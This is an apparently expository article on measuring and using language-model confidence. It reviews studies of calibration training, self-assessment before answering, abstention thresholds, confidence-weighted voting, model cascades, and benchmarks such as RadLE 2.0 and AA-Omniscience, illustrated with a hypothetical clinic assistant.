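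The evidence is less clear on whether calibration rewards reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues prove that, in an overconfident model, changes that improve accuracy tend to conflict with changes that improve calibration, so they reward the answer and the confidence number separately. Across five mathematics tests, the model trained with their method got 60.8% right and the one trained with RLCR got 56.5%, with similar calibration errors (12.8 and 13.9 points). But when Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, RLCR led to slightly higher accuracy on mathematics than either the separate rewards or the standard reward. Any loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on the details of training.

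A clinic that wants its assistant to answer only when confident is concerned instead with whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to 50 of 100 answers, gets 45 of them right, and is less confident and less accurate on the rest. Its confidence in those 50 is only 9 points too high, but because they all have the same score, no threshold can bring the error rate down to 5%. If the model gave 40 of them higher confidence than the other ten, and only one of the 40 was wrong, the clinic could let it answer at least 40 questions within that limit.

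Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, designed a training reward called CARE. It pools answers to different questions, sorts them by confidence, and finds the lowest threshold above which errors stay within a set limit. CARE rewards right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and penalises wrong answers above it and right answers below it. It repeats this for several error limits and also rewards the model for using varied confidence scores.

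After training on mathematics, CARE could answer 42.4% of mathematics questions with at most 5% errors, compared with 0.8% for RLCR. After training on HotpotQA, it could answer 23.6% of questions on other subjects, compared with 12.3% for RLCR. These figures use the threshold that worked best on the test results, so a clinic that must choose its threshold beforehand may not match them. The version trained on mathematics was also 3 points less accurate than RLCR on other subjects.

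### Deciding whether to attempt a question

RLCR produces a confidence estimate only after the model has worked out an answer. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to answer it themselves or delegate it to a stronger model.

The researchers first had each model attempt every training question five times. They labeled a mathematics question solvable if at least one attempt was right. A multiple-choice science question needed at least three right attempts, because guessing is easier. They then taught the model to predict these labels in four ways. Three used supervised fine-tuning, with examples that contained the label alone, the label after an explanation by the same model, or the label after an explanation by a stronger model. The fourth used reinforcement learning,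 with a reward of +1 for a decision that matched the label and −1 for one that did not.

Training can change the ability the model is learning to judge. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 questions and learns to pick out exactly those 80. If training also damages its mathematics and it can now solve only 11 of those 80, its decisions still match the labels from before training but are wrong on 69 questions. Yang and colleagues therefore retested each model after training and scored its decisions against the new results.

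The main score is macro F1. For each decision, F1 combines how often the model was right when it made that decision with how often it made that decision when it should have. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the two decisions. A perfect score is 1, and Qwen3-4B would get 0.43 on mathematics by attempting every problem. The table averages results across six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. "Ability kept" is accuracy after training as a percentage of accuracy before it.

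| Training | Mathematics: macro F1 | Ability kept | Science: macro F1 | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
| Label alone | 0.48 | 33.7% | 0.39 | 19.9% |
| Label and own explanation | 0.71 | 88.4% | 0.61 | 87.6% |
| Label and stronger model's explanation | 0.71 | 90.5% | 0.62 | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 100.8% | 0.64 | 102.0% |

Reinforcement learning did best on both measures, although its lead in self-assessment was small on science. Preserving ability doesn't fully explain its lead on mathematics. When Yang and colleagues mixed ordinary mathematics problems into the supervised training, Qwen3-4B kept all its ability but scored 0.75 in self-assessment, compared with 0.85 for reinforcement learning.

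Measuring agreement between repeated answers is still a strong alternative to training a model to judge its own ability. With five answers per question and no training, it scored 0.78 for Qwen3-4B on mathematics, close to the trained model's 0.80, and 0.75 on science, well above the trained model's 0.64. The trained model's advantage is that it decides before any answer is generated. On mathematics, its explanation and decision took about 151 tokens.

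The decisions also depended on more than general difficulty. Yang and colleagues tested two trained Qwen models on 722 programming problems and compared their decisions with the success rates of OLMoE, a model from another developer. After accounting for OLMoE's success, the decisions still had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the Qwen model's own success. After accounting for the Qwen model's own success, their correlation with OLMoE's success was only 0.04 to 0.09. Moran and Whiting found no such self-knowledge in models without this training, so training may have added it. However, comparison with one outside model can't rule out that the Qwen models learned what is hard for Qwen models in general.

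### A routing test

To test whether these decisions were useful, Yang and colleagues had the small models route 490 mathematics questions. Each small model either answered a question itself or sent it to Qwen3-235B, a much larger model running in the cloud. They compared this with random routing, which sent the same number of questions to the cloud but picked them by chance.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
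|---|---|---|
| Small model answers everything | 60% | 69% |
| Random routing | 65% | 72% |
| Trained model decides | 73% | 80% |
| Large model answers everything | 86% | 86% |
| Questions sent to the cloud by the trained model | 96 | 73 |

The trained Qwen3-1.7B sent 20% of the questions to the cloud and gained half of the possible improvement in accuracy. Qwen3-4B sent 15% and gained about two thirds.

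The training labels were not ideal for routing. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a math question on each independent attempt, it has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. The question will then usually count as solvable, even though a user who gets one answer will probably get a wrong one.

A model's self-confidence also doesn't measure whether the stronger model can help. In a separate science test, Qwen3-1.7B failed on 49.1% of questions. Sending all those failures to Qwen3-32B would have produced correct answers to 29.9% of the test's questions, but both models failed on the remaining 19.2%. Yang and colleagues therefore applied the earlier rule for deferring to a helper, training another router on the expected result of each choice minus a penalty for every cloud call. This router beat the other practical routing methods they tested, but when the penalty was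 high it learned never to delegate.

### Tracking accuracy or tracking consistency

A trained model can predict its accuracy well without detecting its own errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.04. After training, a trained readout of the models' internal activity correlated with their accuracy at 0.73. Part of this gain could come from the change in how confidence was measured.

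Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with accuracy and with consistency. For a question with $M$ options, they define consistency as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, in bits. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one, whether or not it is correct.

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, where the test topics were further from the training topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Across all the models, confidence followed consistency more closely as questions became less similar to the training data.

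The difference matters most for an error that the model makes every time. Suppose the clinic's assistant answers two questions with four options each:

| | Probability of the right option | Probability of the favourite option | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about ibuprofen | 97% | 97% (right) | 0.88 |
| Question about a drug whose guidance has changed | 1% | 97% (wrong) | 0.88 |

The other options have 1% each, so the entropy is 0.24 bits and consistency is 1 − 0.24/2 = 0.88 for both questions. A confidence score that tracks consistency is the same for both, so any threshold that accepts the first answer also accepts the second. Agreement confidence would miss the error for the same reason.

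Qwen3.5-9B showed this problem on medical questions. It was far too confident on many questions that it reliably got wrong, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing among four options. That floor makes sense for a score based on consistency, because the least consistent model divides its probability equally among the options. To predict less than 25%, the model would need some sign that its most probable answer was wrong.

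Consistency tracking appeared early in training and worked across subjects. Accuracy tracking developed later and seems to come from learning which topics the model does well on. It can catch repeated errors, but only on questions like those in the training data. These findings come from small models answering multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. The trained versions could no longer answer questions, so a clinic would still need the original model to answer them.

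### Where training fails to transfer

Some self-assessment carries over to new subjects. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B only on mathematics, and it then chose to attempt 95% of easy programming problems and 11% of hard ones. Before this training, it attempted nearly all of them. Its macro F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.64. Transfer was weaker in other cases. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 on science after training on mathematics, compared with 0.64 after training on science.

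Other methods have also had trouble transferring to different kinds of questions. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), training on marked answers lost its advantage over other methods when the questions changed from trivia to biomedicine. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence signals learned from a model's internal activity transferred between datasets that needed similar reasoning, but not consistently between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *CALIBER* (2026) used mathematics problems to train confidence both before and after reasoning. This improved calibration on science and trivia questions, but clear gaps between confidence and accuracy remained.

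A clinic that trains its assistant on general medical questions should therefore expect it to recognise when its answers are unstable, but not when it is consistently wrong about a particular drug. To catch those errors, the assistant would need training on marked examples about the same drug or closely related ones. Long tasks are a further problem because, according to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, earlier work using calibration rewards trained models' confidence in single answers, not in whether an agent would eventually complete a task with many steps.

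## Experiments at answer time: withholding, voting and routing

A clinic that rents a closed model cannot retrain it but can still use the model's confidence when it answers. The clinic can withhold doubtful answers, take a vote among several solutions to the same question, or route doubtful questions to a stronger model or a person.

Withholding answers can raise the accuracy of those a model still gives, but not the number it gets right. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a threshold withholds 20 wrong answers and 5 right ones. Accuracy on the remaining 75 rises to 87%, but the number of right answers given falls from 70 to 65. Voting and routing can raise that number above 70 because they can replace a wrong answer with a right one.

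### Withholding through the prompt

In most earlier tests, stating a penalty or a threshold in the prompt barely changed how often models abstained. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a fuller prompt in *I-CALM*. It asks for an answer with a confidence score, offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and adds five principles about truthfulness, humility and evidence. The points are only stated in the prompt. Under the reject rule, a model with probability $p$ of being right should answer when $p - (1-p) > 0.4$, or $p > 0.7$.

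The main test used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess to check whether the withheld answer would have been right. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported coverage and error rates.

| Model | Coverage: plain prompt | I-CALM | Error rate on answers: plain prompt | I-CALM | Right answers per 100 questions: plain prompt | I-CALM |
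|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97.0% | 56.4% | 53.3% | 35.5% | 45 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 70.6% | 44.4% | 32.2% | 56 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.3% | 44.7% | 68.3% | 51.5% | 31 | 22 |

By abstaining, GPT-5 mini withheld 9 right answers and about 32 wrong ones per 100 questions. That is a good result for a clinic, but all three models still answered too often under this scoring and would have scored higher by always abstaining. GPT-5 mini's answers were right 64.5% of the time, so they earned an average of 0.29 points each, compared with 0.4 for abstaining.

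Ordinary software that withholds the answers with the lowest stated confidence does about as well as I-CALM on the two newer models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini. At the same coverage, the software's error rate was 32.3% for GPT-5 mini (lower than I-CALM's), 33.0% for Gemini and 57.1% for Llama. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved abstention by an average of 28.7% over the best such alternative, measured as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. Most of that average comes from a 78% gain for Llama, the oldest model. Gemini had a gain of 16% and GPT-5 mini a loss of 8%.

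When the prompt did not ask for a confidence score, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%, and many of the extra abstentions withheld right answers. Without the points, coverage rose to 76% and the error rate to 43%. Llama answered only 0.2% of the questions when a simpler prompt just told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

### Withholding with an adjustable threshold

A threshold outside the model lets a clinic control coverage directly. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with training a model to abstain. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions.

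To compare the two fairly, the researchers set the threshold so that both approaches answered the same share of questions, and then separated two sources of improvement. If a model starts with $E$ errors on $N$ questions, training corrects a net $G$ of them, and the system withholds $W$ wrong answers, the error rate at coverage $c$ is

$$\frac{E - G - W}{cN}$$

A model that gets 40 of 100 questions wrong might withhold 30 of its answers, for a coverage of 70%. If 24 of the withheld answers were wrong, 16 errors remain among the 70 answers it gives, an error rate of 23%. If training also corrects five of those errors, 11 remain, and the error rate falls to 16%.

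By this measure, training a model to abstain adds little over a good threshold. TruthRL is a training method that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not abstentions. Of the questions that the trained model declined to answer, the original model had got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% when answers were instead withheld using a threshold on the original model's semantic entropy, which measures how widely its repeated answers differ in meaning. TruthRL still had a lower error rate because its training had also improved the answers.

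Zhang and colleagues concluded that developers should train the model only for accuracy and use a confidence threshold to decide when it should abstain. Their full method therefore changes the model's weights, but none of the training concerns abstention. The table shows error rates for Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, with and without the accuracy training. In both cases, confidence comes from a probe, a small program trained on answers marked right or wrong to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct.

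| Coverage | Original model | Model trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 18.7% | 14.8% |
| 60% | 8.9% | 5.8% |
| 46% | 5.1% | 3.1% |

A clinic can move between these rows by changing one number. TruthRL's coverage on the same questions varied only from 77% to 79% when it was retrained with three different rewards for abstaining. With coverage matched to that of the standard version of TruthRL, the average error rate across all models and question sets was 26.9% for TruthRL, 31.5% for the original models with a probe and 26.0% for the accuracy-trained models with a probe.

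Withholding more answers can lower the error rate, but it also withholds right answers. When the original Qwen3-8B answers 46% of questions instead of 79%, it gives about 21 fewer right answers and about 12 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most closed models.

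### Weighted votes

In voting, the system samples many solutions to one problem and returns the most common answer. It can also use confidence to refine the vote, by giving more confident solutions more weight or by discarding the least confident ones.

Suppose the clinic's assistant works out a dose five times for each of two patients, and the right dose for both is 40 mg.

| Solution | First patient: dose | Confidence | Second patient: dose | Confidence |
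|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 mg | 0.9 | 60 mg | 0.9 |
| 2 | 40 mg | 0.8 | 60 mg | 0.8 |
| 3 | 60 mg | 0.5 | 40 mg | 0.6 |
| 4 | 60 mg | 0.5 | 40 mg | 0.5 |
| 5 | 60 mg | 0.4 | 40 mg | 0.5 |

For the first patient, a plain vote picks 60 mg by three to two, but weighting the votes by confidence picks the correct dose, 40 mg, by 1.7 to 1.4. For the second patient, the plain vote is right, but the weighted vote wrongly picks 60 mg because the two confident errors add up to 1.7, against 1.6 for the correct solutions. Keeping only the two most confident solutions picks the same dose as the weighted vote in both cases.

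The best-known method of this kind is DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence*. It reads confidence from token probabilities. At each position in a solution, it takes the $k$ most probable next tokens and computes

$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_j$$

Confidence raises the score because, when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token, every alternative has a tiny probability, and improbable tokens raise the score. With $k=2$, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a score of 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8.

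A long solution can contain one bad stretch that an overall average would hide. DeepConf therefore averages the scores over sliding windows of about 2,000 tokens and can judge a solution by its weakest window. This also allows the system to stop a solution partway through:

1. The model writes 16 complete solutions, and the system sets a cut-off that the most confident 10% of them pass.
2. The model starts further solutions, and the system stops each one as soon as a window falls below the cut-off.
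3. The surviving solutions vote, weighted by confidence.
4. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the weight or the number of solutions reaches 512.

Fu and colleagues compared this with a plain vote among 512 complete solutions to each competition mathematics problem. These are six of their 12 combinations of model and test.

| Model | Test | Plain vote | DeepConf | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
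| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 86.4% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76% |

Across all 12, accuracy rose by an average of 1.9 points, though it fell in three. The savings in computation are much more consistent than the gains in accuracy, but some of the savings come from stopping once the solutions agree, which a plain vote could also do. The HMMT test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

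Most of the accuracy gain comes from discarding solutions. When Fu and colleagues kept all 512 solutions and weighted them by average confidence, DeepSeek-8B's score on HMMT rose only from 69.6% to 69.9%. Keeping only the 10% of solutions with the most confident endings raised it to 83.9%. The same filter lowered GPT-OSS-120B's HMMT score from 92.9% to 88.9%, which Fu and colleagues attributed to confident errors. Liu, Liu and Ran also found, in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), that the end of a solution is the most informative about whether it is correct. They trained a small network on the sequence of confidence scores over the last 2,048 tokens of each solution. On several tests, votes weighted by the network's output were more accurate than both unweighted votes and votes weighted by the average confidence of the ending.

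### Why small differences in confidence can matter

A DeepConf successor from November 2026 explains where confidence can change a vote. Ren, Rosenfeld and Thompson (2026), in *Early Signals, Strong Decisions*, let $\mu$ be the average amount that one solution adds to the right answer's lead over its strongest rival, and $\sigma$ the spread of that amount. With $M$ independent solutions, the chance that the vote is right is approximately

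$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{M}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 49% of solutions reach the right answer and 51% reach the same wrong one, a vote among 200 is right about 39% of the time. If weighting has the same effect as reversing those shares, the figure becomes 61%. When 80% of solutions agree, the same small shift changes almost nothing. In tests with Qwen3-8B, confidence did improve accuracy mainly on problems where the vote was nearly tied.

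Ren and colleagues cited this as a reason to judge solutions very early. In their method, PreG, the model writes the first 4,096 tokens of each solution, about 22% of the usual length for Qwen3-8B, and then finishes only the 30% it is most confident in. With the same number of tokens, the model can start 2.2 times as many solutions as usual and finish 0.66 times as many.

Confidence in a solution's opening is a very weak signal. One score had an AUROC of 0.74 on complete mathematics solutions but only 0.55 on openings. Voting amplified even this small advantage. With a budget of a million tokens per problem, Qwen3-8B scored 56.3% on the CMIMC mathematics test with a plain vote, 60.7% with DeepConf's confidence score and 63.4% when PreG was added. PreG matched the older methods' accuracy with fewer tokens in 54 of 60 comparisons, including 27 where it used less than half as many. In a separate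 speed test, it took 41 minutes instead of 59 despite generating 8% more tokens, because fewer long solutions occupied the processors' memory.

The benefit largely disappeared for Qwen3-8B on graduate-level science questions, where confidence scores had AUROCs below 0.6 even when they were based on complete solutions. Some versions of PreG did worse there than a plain vote. A clinic's questions may be more like these than like competition mathematics, so the clinic should measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on its own questions before paying for hundreds of samples.

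Looking things up can also inflate a model's confidence. *Beyond Confidence: Test-Time Scaling for Multi-Turn Search Agents via Retrieval Grounding* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search for documents and then answer. Once a document is in the conversation, the model assigns high probability to any word it copies from the document, even if the document is irrelevant. In the paper's detailed test, average confidence on questions that all eight attempts got wrong was still 87% of its highest level.

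Across 20 combinations of model and test, DeepConf's weights beat a plain vote by more than two points in only three, and did no better than a plain vote in eight. Kook and colleagues instead weighted each answer by the share of its words that appear in its best-matching document, which matched or beat DeepConf in all 20. On one test, their method scored 71.1%, against 65.7% for DeepConf and 62.0% for a plain vote. It would still give a high weight to an answer that quotes the wrong document accurately, such as a clinic assistant's answer taken from the leaflet for the wrong drug.

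### Sending support tickets to a person

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) calculates how much an IT help desk would save by using a model's confidence. The system reads each ticket and either sends it to one of eight queues or passes it to a person. Sending a ticket to the right queue costs 0, passing it to a person costs 1 and sending it to the wrong queue costs 5. With these costs, the reject rule means the system sends a ticket itself only when its chance of being right is at least 80%.

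The calculation uses a public dataset of 47,837 tickets. Nobody deployed the system, the costs are illustrative, and Gupta assumes that the person always picks the right queue. The best-known result comes from logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier trained on the tickets' words, not from a language model.

| Threshold | Tickets sent automatically | Accuracy on those tickets | Cost per ticket |
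|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 0.5 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 0.6 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.7 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| 0.8 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.9 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

Gupta chose the threshold of 0.6 using separate tickets, and it cut the cost by 38.1%. This threshold beats the theoretical 0.8 because the classifier is underconfident. The table implies that the classifier was right about 85% of the time when its confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7, so sending those tickets automatically saved money. It was right about 73% of the time when its confidence was between 0.5 and 0.6, so a person should handle those tickets. Measuring confidence by the gap between the probabilities of the top two queues cut the cost by 38.8%, and a measure based on entropy cut it by 33.6%.

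The language models did badly. Gupta tested four small or inexpensive ones, each with and without example tickets. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, chose the right queue 47.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini with examples reported 100% confidence on every ticket and was right on 45.9%. Recalibration lowered that confidence to 48%, close to the model's actual accuracy but still the same for every ticket. At the 80% threshold, seven of the eight set-ups passed every ticket to a person, and Haiku with examples sent 19 of 1,000 automatically, all correctly.

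Agreement among the eight set-ups was a better signal than stated confidence in most cases. Its AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.77, compared with 0.50 to 0.67, but it requires eight answers per ticket. The comparison between the language models and the trained classifiers also favours the classifiers, which learned from 33,486 marked tickets. The language models saw only the queue names and at most 24 examples, and names such as "Miscellaneous" give little information.

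### Passing hard questions to a stronger model

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and a stronger one takes over when the cheap model's confidence is low. Unlike the trained models that decided before attempting a question, a cascade pays for the first attempt every time. If the cheap model costs $c_1$, the strong one costs $c_2$, and the cheap model keeps a share $s$ of the questions, the average cost is

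$$c_1 + (1-s)\,c_2$$

If the cheap model costs $c_1$ per question and the strong model $c_2$, the cascade costs less on average than always using the strong model only if the cheap model keeps a share $s > c_1/c_2$ of the questions. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) gives an example with $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2.7$. If the cheap model keeps 80% of the questions, the average cost is 1.54, a saving of 43%. If it keeps fewer than 37%, the cascade costs more than the strong model alone.

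Their own method decides by agreement among 16 samples. It uses a set of marked questions to find the highest cut-off, in number of samples, that still includes the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. For a new question, it lists every answer that meets the cut-off. If only one does, the method uses the cheap model's answer. Otherwise, it sends the question to a stronger model. If the 16 samples split 10, 4, 1 and 1, a cut-off of eight leaves one answer, while a cut-off of four leaves two and the question is sent on. With two models and a 95% rate, at most 10% of all questions can get a wrong answer through this rule, if new questions resemble the marked ones. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers. Its savings also assume that both models are sampled 16 times. In this example, 16 samples from the cheap model cost as much as six single answers from the strong one, so the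 method would save nothing compared with asking the strong model once.

Cascades can also raise accuracy for a given budget. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on five benchmarks, including mathematics, trivia and programming. The best two-model cascades beat the best single model within the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points over all questions. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

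Bouchard's explanation concerns what confidence measures. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the accuracy of the cheap and strong models. Let $A_1$ be the AUROC of the cheap model's confidence for its own right and wrong answers, and $A_2$ the AUROC of that same confidence for the strong model's answers. Compared with passing on the same number of questions at random, the average gain in accuracy is

$$a_1(1-a_1)\left(A_1-\tfrac12\right) - a_2(1-a_2)\left(A_2-\tfrac12\right)$$

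Suppose the models are 60% and 80% accurate and $A_1$ is 0.8. If the cheap model's confidence doesn't predict whether the strong model is right, $A_2$ is 0.5 and the gain is 7.2 points. If it predicts both models' correctness equally well, the gain is only 2.4 points, because the strong model also gets many of the passed-on questions wrong. Moran and Whiting's finding that models' confidence mostly reflects shared difficulty is therefore a practical problem for cascades. In Bouchard's simulations, a third model helped on four of five benchmarks when confidence reflected only the current model's correctness, but the gains did not last when confidence also reflected shared difficulty.

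The quality of the confidence score can matter more than the cheap model's accuracy. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of educational assessment, a cascade starting with Claude Haiku matched a large model's accuracy at close to the small model's cost. A cascade starting with a small Gemini model saved money but remained less accurate than the large model, because the Gemini model's confidence hardly varied. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that, on difficult mathematics questions, a large model alone generally beat a cascade once an error cost more than 10 cents. A clinic's errors usually cost far more than that, so it would need strong evidence before letting a cheaper model answer first.

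Evidence on medical questions is mixed. Among Dou and colleagues' 18 multiple-choice benchmarks, a set of medical exam questions was one of those where their method improved most on ordinary cascades, for one family of models. But Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, cite a 2025 study by Fanconi and van der Schaar for the view that cascading on a medical model's own confidence helps little. Tang and Chen argue that this confidence is a poor guide to whether the model is right. If so, a cascade would have no good way to choose which questions to pass on.

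## Professional tests and deployed systems

### A radiology exam that allows "I don't know"

In July 2026, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam), which tests whether AI models leave a diagnosis to a radiologist when they should. For each of 200 cases, a model either gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or replies "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores 0.

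The maximum is 2,000 points, so each case is worth up to 10. Suppose a model gives two diagnoses with full confidence, one right and one wrong, and declines a third case. It scores 10 − 10 + 0 = 0. If it had also declined the case it got wrong, it would have scored 10.

Because a confident mistake loses as many points as a confident right answer gains, the reject rule sets the threshold for answering at only 50%. Most patients would probably want a higher threshold. The confidence scale may also reward models for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a middle rating halves both the gain and the loss, to 5 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right then averages 1 point if it reports middling confidence and 2 points if it reports full confidence. If every lower rating shrinks gains and losses equally, a model scores best by reporting full confidence whenever it is more than 50% sure.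 The Brier penalty used in training avoids this problem.

The radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best of the 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, almost matching the radiologists, but it ranked lower on points, which also take confidence into account. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led a third ranking, for readiness to hand over, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. Open-weight models and models trained specifically for medicine did much worse, attempting nearly every case and often giving wrong answers with medium or high confidence. The CRASH Lab found that several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more often.

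A hospital would need more than the total score to choose a model. Two models that claim full confidence whenever they answer could both score 760, one with 138 right answers and 62 wrong ones, the other with 76 right answers and 124 declined cases. The first would give 62 patients a confident misdiagnosis, while the second would leave most of the cases to radiologists.

Models' accuracy on these difficult cases has risen quickly. On the first version of the exam, the best model got about 30% right in September 2025. Two months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro was reported to get 51%, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). Newer versions of the leading models have come out since RadLE 2.0, so the radiologists' lead may have shrunk.

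### General knowledge with a penalty for mistakes

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which applies similar scoring to factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The test has 3,000 questions, and the models can't look anything up. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining a question neither raises nor lowers it.

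The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Artificial Analysis gives a hallucination rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and an accuracy of 68% for Fable 5.1. The rest of the table is calculated from these figures and the net scores, and is approximate because the published numbers are rounded.

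| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Net score if a mistake cost 3 points | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Gemini made far fewer mistakes. About 7% of Gemini's full answers were wrong, compared with about 24% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 would come out ahead only if the penalty for a mistake were less than about half the credit for a right answer. Gemini lost most of its points by declining questions or answering them only in part, so Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) is too harsh on it in taking the score of 54 as evidence that even the best models are far from reliably accurate.

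A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining too often, since one that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

The test also doesn't show whether a model declined the right questions. If Gemini 4 Carbon had answered the questions it declined and got more than half of them right, its net score would have been higher. To check this, testers would have to ask for a best guess after each refusal, as Zong and colleagues did in their experiment with prompts.

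Kalai and colleagues wanted the main benchmarks to penalise mistakes, and one widely followed ranking now does so to some extent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains how the company combines nine tests into an index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and avoiding hallucinations counts for 5%. A model might get 1,800 of the 3,000 questions right and decline the other 1,200. If it attempts one more and is right, accuracy rises by 1/3,000, which adds 0.0033 points to the index. If it is wrong, the hallucination rate rises by 1/1,200, which subtracts 0.0042 points. A mistake lowers the index by 1.25 times as much as a right answer raises it, so guessing improves this model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 56%.

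Scores have improved greatly in a year. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0. The current version omits questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the real improvement is larger than the rise in scores.

### A clinical tool that declined 19% of questions

Refusal rates from tools in professional use are harder to interpret. *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer* (Lesaca, 2026), written by a psychiatrist, discusses a *Nature Medicine* study in which general-purpose models outperformed specialised clinical tools. One specialised tool, UpToDate Expert AI, reportedly declined 19% of real clinical questions, far more than the general-purpose models did. Lesaca argues that such refusals may protect patients and that tests shouldn't automatically count them as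 failures.

That may be so, but the 19% figure doesn't show that the tool would have got those questions wrong. Suppose a tool would get 75 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and it declines 19. If all 19 are among the 25 it would have got wrong, it gives 75 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and its accuracy rises to 93%. If it declines questions at random, it gives about 61 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its accuracy stays at 75%. In that case, doctors have to look up 19 more questions themselves, and the answers they do get from the tool are no more reliable than before.

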